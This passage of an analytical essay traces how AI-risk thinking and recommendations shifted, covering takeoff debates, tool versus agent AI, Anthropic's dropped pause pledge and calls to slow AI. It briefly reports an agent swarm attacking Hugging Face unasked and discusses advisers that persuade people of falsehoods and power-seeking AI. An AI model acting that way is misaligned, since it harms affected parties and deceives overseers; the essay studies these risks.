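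In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at FHI, criticised the classic arguments for AI risk in an interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He doubted that AI would arrive as a "brain in a box", a single system that becomes generally intelligent while the rest of the world has changed little. He also argued that the classic arguments show only that a very capable machine could have almost any goal, not that developers are likely to build one with a bad goal. One listener put the chance of a takeoff in under six months at about 50% just after reading Bostrom. That estimate had fallen to 10–30% before the interview, which lowered it further to 5–20%.

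The timing suggests that arguments played a large part in changing minds. Christiano and Grace had made their case before GPT-3, the first language model to impress many outsiders, came out in mid-2020, so chatbots can't have persuaded them. They did have some evidence, though, because they could already see AI improving step by step at image recognition and games. Hanson had made some of the same points in 2008, when there was much less evidence.

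Part of the shift may also have come from a change in who belonged to the community. A reader of Adamczewski's essay pointed out that some people in 2010 already thought the main danger was bad people using AI. They may have joined the community later. Another reader doubted that most people had ever thought a jump probable. Many may have put its probability well below 50% and still considered it worth preparing for, in which case they had less to give up.

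Not everyone dropped the idea. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argues against an intelligence explosion lasting days or hours. Its author wrote it because variants of the idea still seemed to drive arguments about AI risk. Yudkowsky has admitted that deep learning, the method behind today's systems, became powerful and general much sooner than he had told Hanson it would, but he takes this as a sign that reality can be more extreme than he had pictured.

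### Tools instead of agents

Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell at the time, proposed the second framework in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), while explaining why he would not recommend donating to MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the user the best one. The user can ignore the suggestion.

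He described the difference between a tool and an agent as one step in a program. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Since almost all software could run as a tool, he thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default too.

This theory strongly affected Karnofsky's advice to donors. He imagined that MIRI had built an agent whose goals were supposedly proven safe, and that 100 of the world's most qualified people had checked the proof. He still thought disaster more than 90% likely if MIRI switched it on, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He expected a tool to be safer, and it could help researchers work out how to build a safe agent later. He therefore thought MIRI's work might increase the danger, and that withholding money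 would probably serve MIRI's mission better than donating.

Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that a good adviser is harder to build than it sounds. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence to cure cancer, people may be unable to check the reasoning and have to trust it. If its builders tell it to give only advice that people find convincing, it may learn to convince them of falsehoods. He also denied that most software waits for permission. Cars adjust their own stability control and trading programs place orders in microseconds, because asking a person takes too long or adds too little.

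Early chatbots were close to what Karnofsky had described. They answered questions, and the user decided what to do with the answers. But developers soon connected the same models to web browsers and other software and let them work alone for long periods. As Kokotajlo had predicted in 2021, companies were selling such agents by 2025. Turning a model that gives advice into one that acts took little extra engineering, so the distinction between tool and agent looks much less firm than it did in 2012.

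Yudkowsky's point about the drawbacks of asking people explains this fairly well, and he made it more than ten years before companies sold agents widely. But most people probably stopped relying on the distinction because they saw the agents. The systems on sale don't settle his other point, about advisers that mislead people, because nobody has built an adviser as powerful as he had in mind.

Karnofsky had also considered the objection that people would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would ignore MIRI's theory as well, so the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. That advice doesn't depend on tools outcompeting agents. The proposal to build tools instead of agents has since returned. Since 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has promoted a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act.

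The forecast that developers would mostly build tools rather than agents was wrong, but the success of agents doesn't settle whether developers should mostly build tools.

### Goals written in by hand

Karnofsky's post also clearly summarises the third framework, which he was attacking. On this view, an advanced AI would have a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible outcome, and would try to maximise that number. Since people value only a tiny fraction of possible outcomes, almost any utility function would lead to disaster unless its designers took great care. In one of Bostrom's examples, programmers tell an AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces into permanent grins.

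The resulting advice was to study the mathematics of goals. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky insisted that programmers should not give an AI a list of things they happened to like, such as socialism or making people happy. He wanted the AI to work out what humanity as a whole would want after careful reflection. He also wrote that English sentences like "make people happy" could not describe the values of a safe AI.

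Language models have made much of this look out of date. Developers train them on huge amounts of text, then on examples and ratings of good behaviour, rather than writing their goals as a formula. The resulting models usually understand what people mean. For example, a chatbot asked how to make a sad friend smile will typically suggest something like a phone call.

A reader of *Hard Takeoff* anticipated some of this in 2008. He thought that an AI's program would be fairly small and its mind would consist of a vast number of learned numerical values, as in a neural network. He concluded that an AI might have as much trouble rewriting its own mind as people have rewriting theirs, although it could still build a better successor. This objection was available to both sides of the debate, but observed systems changed people's minds much more than the objection did.

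Defenders of the old view reply that they never expected the machine to misunderstand what people want. The AI in Bostrom's example may know that people don't want paralysed faces and still produce them, because its goal is smiles. Yudkowsky's 2008 text partly supports this reply. He wrote that testing could not guarantee that programmers had transmitted their values to a machine, which is a claim about the machine's goals rather than its understanding.

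But his claim about English sentences now looks wrong. AI companies write rules for their models in ordinary language and train the models to follow them, with fair success so far. His claim about testing is still unresolved, because researchers can't yet reliably check what goals a model has.

Much current work therefore drops the assumption that a programmer writes an AI system's goals as a formula, but keeps the concern that the goals will be wrong, now because training gives the system goals nobody chose. *Artificial Intelligence*, an academic review by Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, begins with the argument that advanced AI systems may seek power because power helps with almost any goal. That argument applies equally well whether a programmer wrote the goal or the system acquired it in training.

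### Recursive self-improvement comes back

In 2026 AI companies began to report that AI was doing a growing share of the work of building AI. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code it adopted in May. In September it reported that Claude led 26% of its AI research, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The same month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry".

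These are a company's figures about itself, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. Writing most of the code also doesn't mean doing most of the research, and estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers still differ widely.

If AI is starting to improve itself, it is doing so through people and AI agents working together to train the next model, rather than through the closed loop Yudkowsky described, in which a program rewrites its own code. This training takes enormous amounts of computing power and data, whereas in 2008 Yudkowsky thought a well-designed mind would need less of both than a person does. He expected a small group of teachers, and later a huge pool of electronic data, to be enough.

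The process doesn't look local so far, either. The leading American company was at most two months ahead of its American rivals in early 2026, which is roughly what Hanson expected if information leaks. He mostly disputed that one small project would keep extremely fast growth to itself, and never denied that such growth was possible. His own favourite route to advanced AI, copying human brains into computers, has played no part in this.

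A small lead could still become a large one. If AI made research ten times faster, a two-month lead would amount to 20 months of progress at the old pace. AI 2027 puts about a year between automated programming and superintelligence. That is far longer than hours or weeks, but within the two years that Yudkowsky allowed in 2008.

The theory has been only partly vindicated since it was abandoned. Its claim that AI would help to improve AI now has some support, but the evidence so far is against its claims about a single program and efficient learning. Nobody can yet test its claim about speed.

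### Learning by elimination

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos offered one way to judge a record like this. He thought scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of ideas that its supporters won't give up and a belt of looser assumptions that they change when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if its supporters only explain away failures after they happen.

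Astronomers noticed in the 19th century that Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and in 1846 they found Neptune where they had calculated it should be. When Mercury also deviated from its predicted orbit, some of them predicted another unknown planet, which they called Vulcan, but nobody found it.

The core of Yudkowsky's framework is roughly that AI able to improve AI will escape human control unless somebody solves the problem of its goals first. His assumptions about a takeoff within weeks, a single project and efficient learning can be revised without giving up that core. Allowing two years for takeoff instead of a week protected the core but produced no new predictions. Believers in a gradual takeoff have done somewhat better, since they expected useful but flawed systems to spread through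 the economy over a long period, and this has happened.

Lakatos didn't think scientists should drop a programme as soon as it starts to degenerate, because some recover. In 1815 the chemist William Prout proposed that all atomic weights are multiples of hydrogen's, but chlorine's turned out to be about 35.5. The idea seemed wrong until the 20th century, when scientists discovered that chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37. Recursive self-improvement may be making a similar recovery, with the same central idea but different details.

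On this reading, people who discard theories are learning by elimination, but elimination helps less than it seems to. Suppose somebody gives a 40% chance to a sudden takeoff, 40% to a gradual one, and 20% to something nobody has thought of. If she then rules out a sudden takeoff, the chance of a gradual one rises to 67%, and the chance of something nobody has thought of rises to 33%. She has learned something, but she should also be more worried that the correct theory is one nobody has thought of.

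### A reason to distrust present theories

In 1981, the philosopher Larry Laudan listed theories that had been successful in their day but that scientists now consider false, such as the theory that heat is a fluid. He concluded from these examples that today's successful theories will probably turn out to be false too. Philosophers call this argument the pessimistic induction.

Kyle Stanford argued in 2006 that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own, although the evidence of the time supported those theories just as well. He called these unconceived alternatives. Garfinkel argued similarly that if people had failed until recently to notice important problems with the classic arguments about AI, they should also doubt how well they can assess the new ones.

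One reply to Laudan is that many of the theories on his list were never successful in a demanding sense, because they hadn't made surprising predictions that came true. This reply does little to defend theories in AI strategy, which have also made few such predictions and so are closer to the theories on Laudan's list than to modern physics.

A better reply is that scientists often keep the part of a theory that was responsible for its success. In the 1820s Augustin-Jean Fresnel derived equations for how light reflects by assuming that light was a vibration in an invisible substance called the ether. Physicists later gave up the ether but kept the equations. Similarly, strategists have given up the handwritten formula but kept the idea that a capable AI with the wrong goals is dangerous. Because it is easy to say afterwards which part mattered, anyone who defends a current theory this way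 should say now which parts they expect to survive.

Laudan's argument also requires counting the theories that survived, because a list of abandoned theories can't show how often theories fail. A simple rule for estimating chances from small samples is (failures + 1) / (theories + 2). If three out of three theories have failed, this rule gives the next one an 80% chance of failing. If researchers instead listed every framework that strategists took seriously in 2010 and found that four out of 12 had failed, the rule would give 36%. Nobody seems to have made such a list.

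Stanford's argument only partly fits the history of AI. The reader who described a learned mind in 2008 had thought of an important alternative and posted it directly under Yudkowsky's argument, but hardly anyone gave it much weight. This diagnosis is more hopeful than Stanford's, because people can pay more attention to objections they already have. But neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson built his case around programs that learn to predict text, which turned out to be the route that mattered.

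### When a new theory counts as progress

A new theory of advanced AI should explain what the old one got right and where it went wrong, and it should be at least as precise. Adamczewski found that supporters of the arguments that replaced Bostrom's had generally set them out in less detail. This is a problem because a vague argument can last longer than a precise one just by being harder to refute.

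People should also change their conclusions when they lose a reason for them. Suppose someone thinks that a sudden takeoff and a gradual loss of control each carry an independent 10% chance of catastrophe. Her total is 19%, since 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If she gives up the first argument, her total should fall to 10%. If it stays at 19%, she either has new evidence for the second argument or has decided on the answer in advance. Someone who discovered the second argument only after giving up the first may reasonably keep about the same total.

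Researchers would also need to know why people switched. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human…* describes a more recent change among people who give great weight to the far future. They used to worry mostly about human extinction and now worry more about extreme concentrations of power. Its author sees good reasons for the change, such as more promising work on AI's goals, but also finds social causes plausible, and is unsure how much to conclude from the change. Asking people at the time which argument or event changed their minds would help separate the good reasons from the social causes.

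Most of all, supporters of a new theory should predict something that supporters of its rivals would not, before anybody knows the answer. Those who expect self-improvement to be gradual and shared could predict that the leading company will stay less than six months ahead of its nearest rival even after AI does most of the research. Those who expect a local takeoff should predict a growing lead. If both groups wrote down their predictions now, along with how they would measure the lead, whichever side was wrong would find it much harder to explain the result away.

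## Recommendations that were reversed

A reversal is a switch from recommending something about AI to recommending against it, or the other way round. People can do this without giving up a theory. A reversal may be a sign of better judgement, since people who learn will sometimes discover that their old advice was wrong. But people also reverse their advice because the world has changed, or because following it now means giving up more.

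### Bostrom's list from 2014

Finding reversals requires a dated record of what people advised. Nick Bostrom provided one in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a lecture he gave in Oxford in July 2014, where he listed things that somebody trying to reduce existential risk should want more or less of. He called the list very tentative, and he considered only which direction would be better for each item, not whether anybody could influence it.

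Bostrom wanted slower progress in computer hardware because faster computers would probably bring AI sooner, leaving less time to prepare, and might let people build it without really understanding it. He wanted AI to arrive a little later than it otherwise would. He thought the first successful project should ideally be many years ahead of the next, so that it could slow down at the end and add safety measures. He also wanted faster progress on controlling AI and on improving human intelligence by biological means. He found it very hard to tell whether more economic growth would be better.

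Most of Bostrom's advice about AI itself has survived. Hardly anyone disputes that work on controlling AI should go faster, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic now wants AI progress to slow down partly to make time for it. A long lead is still attractive for the reason Bostrom gave, though no American company had one in early 2026. Amodei also acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that being ahead has the drawback of speeding up the whole field.

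Advice on hardware has changed more. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei backs restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, so that a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States. Bostrom's reasons, by contrast, applied to hardware everywhere. Improving human intelligence has probably lost its urgency, though no one decided against it. A child born in 2026 with enhanced intelligence would be only nine in 2035, and many current forecasts for advanced AI are earlier than that.

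Bostrom already preferred slower AI in 2014. Later calls to slow it down came from a change in whether people thought they should try, not from a reversal of that preference.

### Five questions about a reversal

Five questions help to show whether a reversal came from better judgement. What did people advise before? What do they advise now? What reason did they give for the change? Was that reason available to them earlier? What else changed, such as their interests or the pressure on them?

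A recommendation may be reversed because of new evidence, a new argument, changed circumstances or changed incentives. Suppose a doctor stops prescribing a drug. If a trial has shown that the drug never worked, she is responding to new evidence. If she has noticed a flaw in an old trial that she had read many times, she has a new argument. If her patient has recovered, the circumstances have changed, and the original prescription may have been right. If the maker of a rival drug has started paying her, her incentives have changed. Only the new argument clearly comes from better reasoning, and even then it is unclear why she didn't notice the flaw sooner.

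### Trying to slow AI down

For years, people who worried about extinction from AI mostly dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down, though they often avoided speeding it up, according to Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022). Grace lists several of their reasons, some from the blogger Scott Alexander. They thought that if careful developers slowed down, reckless ones would overtake them, and coordinating the whole world looked hopeless. They also thought that campaigning against AI progress would alienate AI developers, whose friendship was useful for getting them to take safety seriously. In 2014, Bostrom had described a similar argument about nanotechnology, that a small group achieves more by befriending the researchers than by opposing their funding.

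Grace replied that people often hold back valuable technologies. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Hardly any country pursues human cloning, even though no explicit international agreement forbids it. Technologies can also be slow to arrive when nobody is holding them back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace also complained of a double standard, because people willing to attempt the enormous task of making superintelligence safe rejected slowing AI down as too ambitious.

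Her first guess on whether to slow down was a strong "probably", but she didn't claim to know that any particular slowdown would be good. She wanted people to think properly about slowing down before ruling it out.

Argument seems to have driven this change. ChatGPT came out about three weeks before Grace's essay, but it can't have prompted the idea, because she had been discussing it for many months. People seemed to be persuaded as she argued with them. But they could have had this argument much earlier, since almost all her historical examples were available in 2014 and seeing the double standard took no knowledge of language models.

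Grace suggests some less respectable reasons why they didn't. Some hoped AI would arrive in time to save them from dying of old age. Others disliked sounding like Luddites, enjoyed the intellectual challenge of building minds, or felt uncomfortable about obstructing other people's projects. As far as anyone knows, these motives were as strong in 2022 as before, so they are a better explanation for the delay than for the change.

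It is harder to say why the idea spread after 2022. ChatGPT made the danger easier to imagine, and in March 2023 a public letter calling for a pause made the proposal familiar. Her arguments, the new evidence and the publicity all came within a few months, and nobody seems to have surveyed strategists at the time about which mattered most.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

MIRI spent most of its first two decades on the mathematics of safe AI. Bostrom mentioned in 2014 that its staff were working hard on the control problem. In late 2020 MIRI announced that its main research effort since 2017 had largely failed, and in January 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

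MIRI's two main stated reasons were that it thought technical research was very unlikely to succeed in time and that the public and officials had become more willing to listen. The first reason rests on new evidence, which MIRI got by trying the research and failing. Karnofsky had doubted MIRI's plan in 2012, but he couldn't have known how the later research would turn out. The second reason is a change in circumstances. MIRI already knew in 2020 that its research was going badly, but it made public advocacy its priority only after ChatGPT, which suggests that the more receptive audience mattered a great deal.

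MIRI sells no AI products, so it had no obvious commercial reason to change. But an organisation whose main project has failed needs something else to offer its donors and staff, and advocacy was one option. A critic could also say that MIRI reversed its view of what it should do but kept its belief that advanced AI would probably be catastrophic.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set levels of AI capability and required stronger safeguards at each one. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

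In February 2026 Anthropic replaced this with a weaker commitment. Under version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company will delay a highly capable model if it is clearly in the lead and can't make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only while it thinks its lead is significant. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't. Otherwise it promises to publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months, along with a list of safety goals that are not hard commitments. It kept the safeguards it already had.

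The policy's stated reason is competition. If one company pauses while others continue, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) adds that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND considers its own strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

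Karnofsky (2026), who now works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly to correct design flaws. He doesn't think the lack of regulation was recent news. One flaw was that declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger enormous costs or a pause, which put pressure on Anthropic's staff to conclude that it hadn't.

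The argument about competition was available in 2023, when METR, which helped develop the idea of such policies, suggested that companies include an escape clause in case their rivals rushed ahead. The first version of Anthropic's policy had a narrow clause for an "extreme emergency", and the second version, in October 2024, had a broader one. Anthropic therefore knew about the problem from the start and gave it more weight later.

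Anthropic learned from experience that the thresholds were ambiguous. In May 2025 it added safeguards to some models because it could no longer show that they posed a low risk of helping people make biological or chemical weapons. More than nine months later, after paying for a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that pauses in this situation can't easily persuade governments that anything is wrong.

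The pledge was also about to become much harder to keep. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next important thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide the required security by then without pausing, possibly for years, or taking a step that would set the company back almost as much. Karnofsky has disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her.

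In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reads the change as Anthropic basically giving up on hard commitments and relying on arguments it finds reasonable. Another critic says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Karnofsky accepts that people could easily get this impression and that Anthropic is responsible for it.

Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to see it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they would rather it admitted this than maintained a promise it wouldn't keep. But they still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also point out that if competition is the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for regulation.

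New evidence explains part of this reversal, because Anthropic found that its thresholds didn't work as planned, but changed incentives could explain it too. To separate the two, we would need to know whether Anthropic would have dropped the pledge if the thresholds had been just as ambiguous but ten years away. Anthropic has published nothing that settles this, and its own staff may not know.

### Anthropic's call for a slowdown

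Seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause alone, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. The two positions are compatible, because a company may refuse to stop while its rivals continue but be willing to stop if they stop too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem across the industry, where companies increasingly want a slowdown but none can slow down alone without falling behind.

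In February, Karnofsky wrote that he didn't see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem and didn't think it plausible that other developers would slow down too. In September, Amodei proposed that they slow down. Either the two men disagreed or something changed in between.

More people in the industry had become willing to say so publicly. On 28 July employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and 1,324 when the programmer Simon Willison wrote about it. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee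 Open Letter*, they were asking for the means to slow down later and didn't call for an immediate slowdown.

Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), writing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

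Neither reason was available in February in anything like this form, so of these reversals, this is the one most clearly based on new evidence.

Amodei also defends his earlier opposition to a pause. He thinks slowing down in 2023 "made little sense" because developers could not have used the extra time well. The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people significantly, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn a lot from today's models, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

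This is a good reason to think that a slowdown in 2023 would have done little for research on making models safe, but people could have used the time in other ways. Amodei now wants independent evaluators working inside AI companies, common standards among companies in democratic countries, and some coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November, but the other two steps will probably take much longer. People could have started on all three in 2023, because none requires a dangerous model to study. Fortune (2026) reports that the signatories of the July letter believed the world still lacked the tools to control the pace of AI. Bostrom had already made the general point in 2014 that more time allows more preparation.

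Anthropic's situation had changed too. It had confidentially filed draft paperwork to sell shares to the public, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. American officials had also begun to restrict new models. Fortune reports that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own. A company facing such restrictions may prefer rules it helped write.

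Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that readers' interpretations of the essay ranged from a marketing ploy before the share sale to a proposal that was nowhere near enough. Anthropic's incentives are mixed. Warning that AI is extremely powerful may impress investors, and a slowdown could protect a leading company from rivals who are catching up. But investors also pay for growth, which a real slowdown would reduce. Anthropic has committed itself to accepting outside evaluators whatever its competitors do, which is a sacrifice, though a much smaller one than slowing down on its own would be.

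Amodei has changed his advice on whether to slow AI development, but not on whether to stop or pause it, which in November he still called "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether this counts as a reversal depends on how broadly one defines his position. Others go much further. The Center for AI Safety reports that more than 50,000 people signed a Future of Life Institute letter supporting a moratorium on superintelligence. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic still races towards superintelligence to set a good example, which encourages its rivals to race as well.

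### Publishing AI research

Advice on whether to publish AI research openly has changed more than once, and the reasons are hard to separate. OpenAI promised in 2015 to encourage its researchers to publish. In 2023 it withheld most technical details of GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Either reason would have been enough, so we can't tell from the decision which one mattered.

The safety argument wasn't new. As one way of slowing AI down, Grace suggested that AI companies publish less research that helps other companies. She mentioned the physicist Leo Szilárd, who helped keep nuclear research out of journals in the 1940s so that it wouldn't help Germany. But the commercial pressure was much greater in 2023 than in 2015 because OpenAI had started selling its models.

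Not everyone has moved in the same direction. According to The Next Web, the AI companies whose employees signed the July 2026 letter had championed openness only days earlier. Willison reports that Anthropic warned about misuse but said it had never advocated a ban on models that anyone can download. These positions don't amount to a single reversal, because someone could consistently want such models to be legal and want companies to keep their most advanced methods secret.

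### What the number of reversals shows

How often strategists reverse their advice does not show whether they have good judgement or are learning. The table shows four invented advisers who each make ten recommendations for or against something. Reversing a wrong recommendation makes it right, and reversing a right one makes it wrong.

| Adviser | Right at first | Wrong advice reversed | Right advice reversed | Total reversals | Right at the end |
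|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amy** | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| **Bill** | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| **Carla** | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| **Dev** | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Amy and Bill each reversed one recommendation, but Amy had only one mistake to correct, while Bill had five and corrected one. Carla and Dev each reversed five recommendations. Carla corrected all her mistakes, but Dev ended up worse than he started. The number of reversals alone doesn't distinguish Amy from Bill or Carla from Dev.

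The table is also a fair measure of judgement only if the right advice stays the same over time. If slowing AI down was pointless in 2023 and necessary in 2026, as Amodei believes, advisers would have had to reverse their advice to be right both times. Vague advice makes the count even less useful, because somebody who has only ever recommended "responsible development" will never have to reverse it.

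We learn more from whether a reversal served the adviser's interests than from the number of reversals. When a company drops a promise just before keeping it would harm its interests, good reasoning and self-interest would each explain the decision. Self-interest is a much less likely explanation when people give up advice that benefits them. MIRI's admission that its research had largely failed is therefore better evidence of honest updating than Anthropic's change of policy, even if Anthropic's reasons were equally sound.

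Organisations could make their reversals easier to judge by writing down, next to each recommendation, what would lead them to change it. Anthropic did part of this in 2023, when it described the conditions under which it would pause and an emergency in which it might loosen its own restrictions. But it didn't foresee how ambiguous its thresholds would be. Its decision in 2026 would have been much easier to attribute to the evidence if it had written then that it would reconsider the pledge when nobody could tell whether a model had crossed a threshold.

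## How often considerations that overturn a strategy are discovered

People sometimes reverse their advice because somebody has noticed an argument or fact they had missed. In his 2014 lecture, Bostrom called this a crucial consideration if it overturns a conclusion about where to direct effort instead of just adjusting it. His example is a hiker who is working out how much water she can pour away to lighten her load when she notices that her compass needle has come loose. Even if she has calculated the water correctly, she doesn't know whether she is walking in the right direction.

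Finding a crucial consideration is progress, but it also means people had been putting their effort into the wrong thing. A high rate of discovery could therefore indicate good research or shaky conclusions.

### Deliberation ladders

Successive crucial considerations can point in opposite directions on the same question. Bostrom calls such a sequence a deliberation ladder. One of his examples is whether people who worry about existential risk should support more funding for nanotechnology. Parts of this example come from Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation*.

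| Step | Consideration | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nanotechnology could improve medicine, manufacturing and clean energy. | Fund it |
| 2 | It could also produce new weapons of mass destruction. | Don't fund it |
| 3 | Somebody will develop it anyway, and the danger is greater if irresponsible people do. | Fund it |
| 4 | Responsible people are already ahead, so extra money would only leave less time to prepare. | Don't fund it |
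| 5 | Nobody will prepare seriously until a huge project is under way. A project that starts earlier takes longer, which leaves more time to prepare. | Fund it as much as possible |
| 6 | Superintelligent AI could remove the danger from nanotechnology, but not the other way round, so AI should come first. | Oppose funding |
| 7 | Opposing it would antagonise scientists, whose cooperation is worth more than any effect on funding. | Don't oppose it |

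The conclusion changes at every step, and Bostrom sees no clear reason to think the seventh is the last. Strategists have made arguments like those in steps 3, 4 and 7 about AI itself.

An adviser who stopped at step 2 gives almost the same advice as one who reached step 6, so nobody can tell from the advice alone which of them has thought harder.

### Why there are so many, and how to respond

Bostrom thinks these ladders are especially likely for thoroughgoing utilitarians, who want to produce as much well-being as possible across the whole future. People have learned from billions of attempts to live a good ordinary life, but nobody has experience of steering civilisation over millions of years. The goal is also hard to understand. For example, it is unclear how anybody could add to the total well-being of an infinite universe. We may be close enough to a turning point in history, such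 as the arrival of superintelligence, to see some of what will matter, but too far away for the right action to be obvious. Researchers had also recently found concepts that kept leading to new discoveries, and had not yet exhausted those concepts.

Much of this applies to AI strategy even for people who aren't utilitarians. Somebody who only wants her grandchildren to survive the arrival of advanced AI has no earlier arrivals to learn from either. Bostrom's reasons also suggest that the rate of discovery should fall as researchers exhaust the new concepts, but may rise as advanced AI gets closer and they can see more of what matters.

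Even trivial decisions can look different after enough thought. Bostrom imagines a secretary in Oxford's computer science department who sets up a mailing list that saves everyone a little time. The list's main effect might be to bring AI slightly closer, in which case she has probably made the world worse on average.

He doesn't claim to have a neat solution, but he suggests avoiding hasty, irreversible actions, funding more analysis, giving more weight to nearer goals, and improving humanity's ability to think wisely about such questions. He also advises people to change their estimates less than a new argument seems to justify, because people occasionally find another crucial consideration. His slides compare this to chess programs. A program can't calculate a whole game, so it looks some moves ahead and roughly scores the position. If it stops in the middle of an exchange of pieces, the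 score will be misleading, so good programs keep calculating until the position is quiet.

Suppose a donor thinks that a research programme does 10 units of good, and then hears an argument that it does 10 units of harm. If later arguments have cancelled out about 30% of the arguments like this that she has heard before, her new estimate should be:

0.7 × (−10) + 0.3 × 10 = −4

She should still stop funding the programme, but she has much less reason to campaign against it. Nobody seems to know what figure should replace the 30% for AI strategy. Finding out would require a record of past arguments and what became of them.

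### Attempts to take stock

Daniel (2020), in *What are novel major insights from longtermist macrostrategy or global priorities research*, asked users of the EA Forum what researchers had discovered since 2015 about how present actions affect the long-term future. To count, an insight had to be new to everybody, not just newly popular, and about as important as three examples from before 2015. These were longtermism (the view that influencing the far future matters enormously), the claim that humanity is now more likely than nature to cause human extinction, and the claim that AI could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and not necessarily in the best way. He thought the unilateralist's curse was borderline. This is the problem that when any one of many people can act alone, the most optimistic may go ahead even if all the others expect harm.

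Tobias Baumann answered that there had been no insights above this bar, though he thought researchers had made significant progress by refining and spreading older ideas. Daniel agreed that probably no insight had been both major and new.

Candidates often failed because they dated from before 2015, not because they were unimportant. One was patient philanthropy, which means investing money to give away more later. Baumann pointed out that Robin Hanson had written about this in 2011 and that Benjamin Franklin had arguably done it in 1790. Another was Hanson's book about a society of human minds copied into computers, but he had published its biggest ideas in 1994. Baumann thought views about the future of AI had changed enough to count as major. But this was several changes rather than one insight, and many of the criticisms behind them were made before 2015.

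Ajeya Cotra, who was then helping to decide how Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) should spend its money, objected that counting "major insights" implies that only big ideas are significant progress. She thought such ideas were easier to find when the subject was new, and she didn't expect later progress to take the same form. She had found some newer work useful for setting priorities, although none of it was definitive. It covered when AI will arrive, how fast it will take off and what happens if there are several powerful systems.

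Cotra's objection seems right. If a funder's best estimate of when advanced AI will arrive moves from 2050 to 2035, the funder may need a completely different plan, even though nobody has had a new idea. A count of ideas would miss this, along with most of the work the funder needs to decide how much to spend on what.

Another difficulty is that people take a long time to recognise an important idea. Owen Cotton-Barratt described how somebody might suggest an idea as a joke, then seriously, then explain it to a few friends, then publish an unconvincing blog post, and only years later see most of the field accept it. Daniel added that scientists sometimes overlook a paper for decades. One example is Frank Rosenblatt's 1958 paper on artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's AI.

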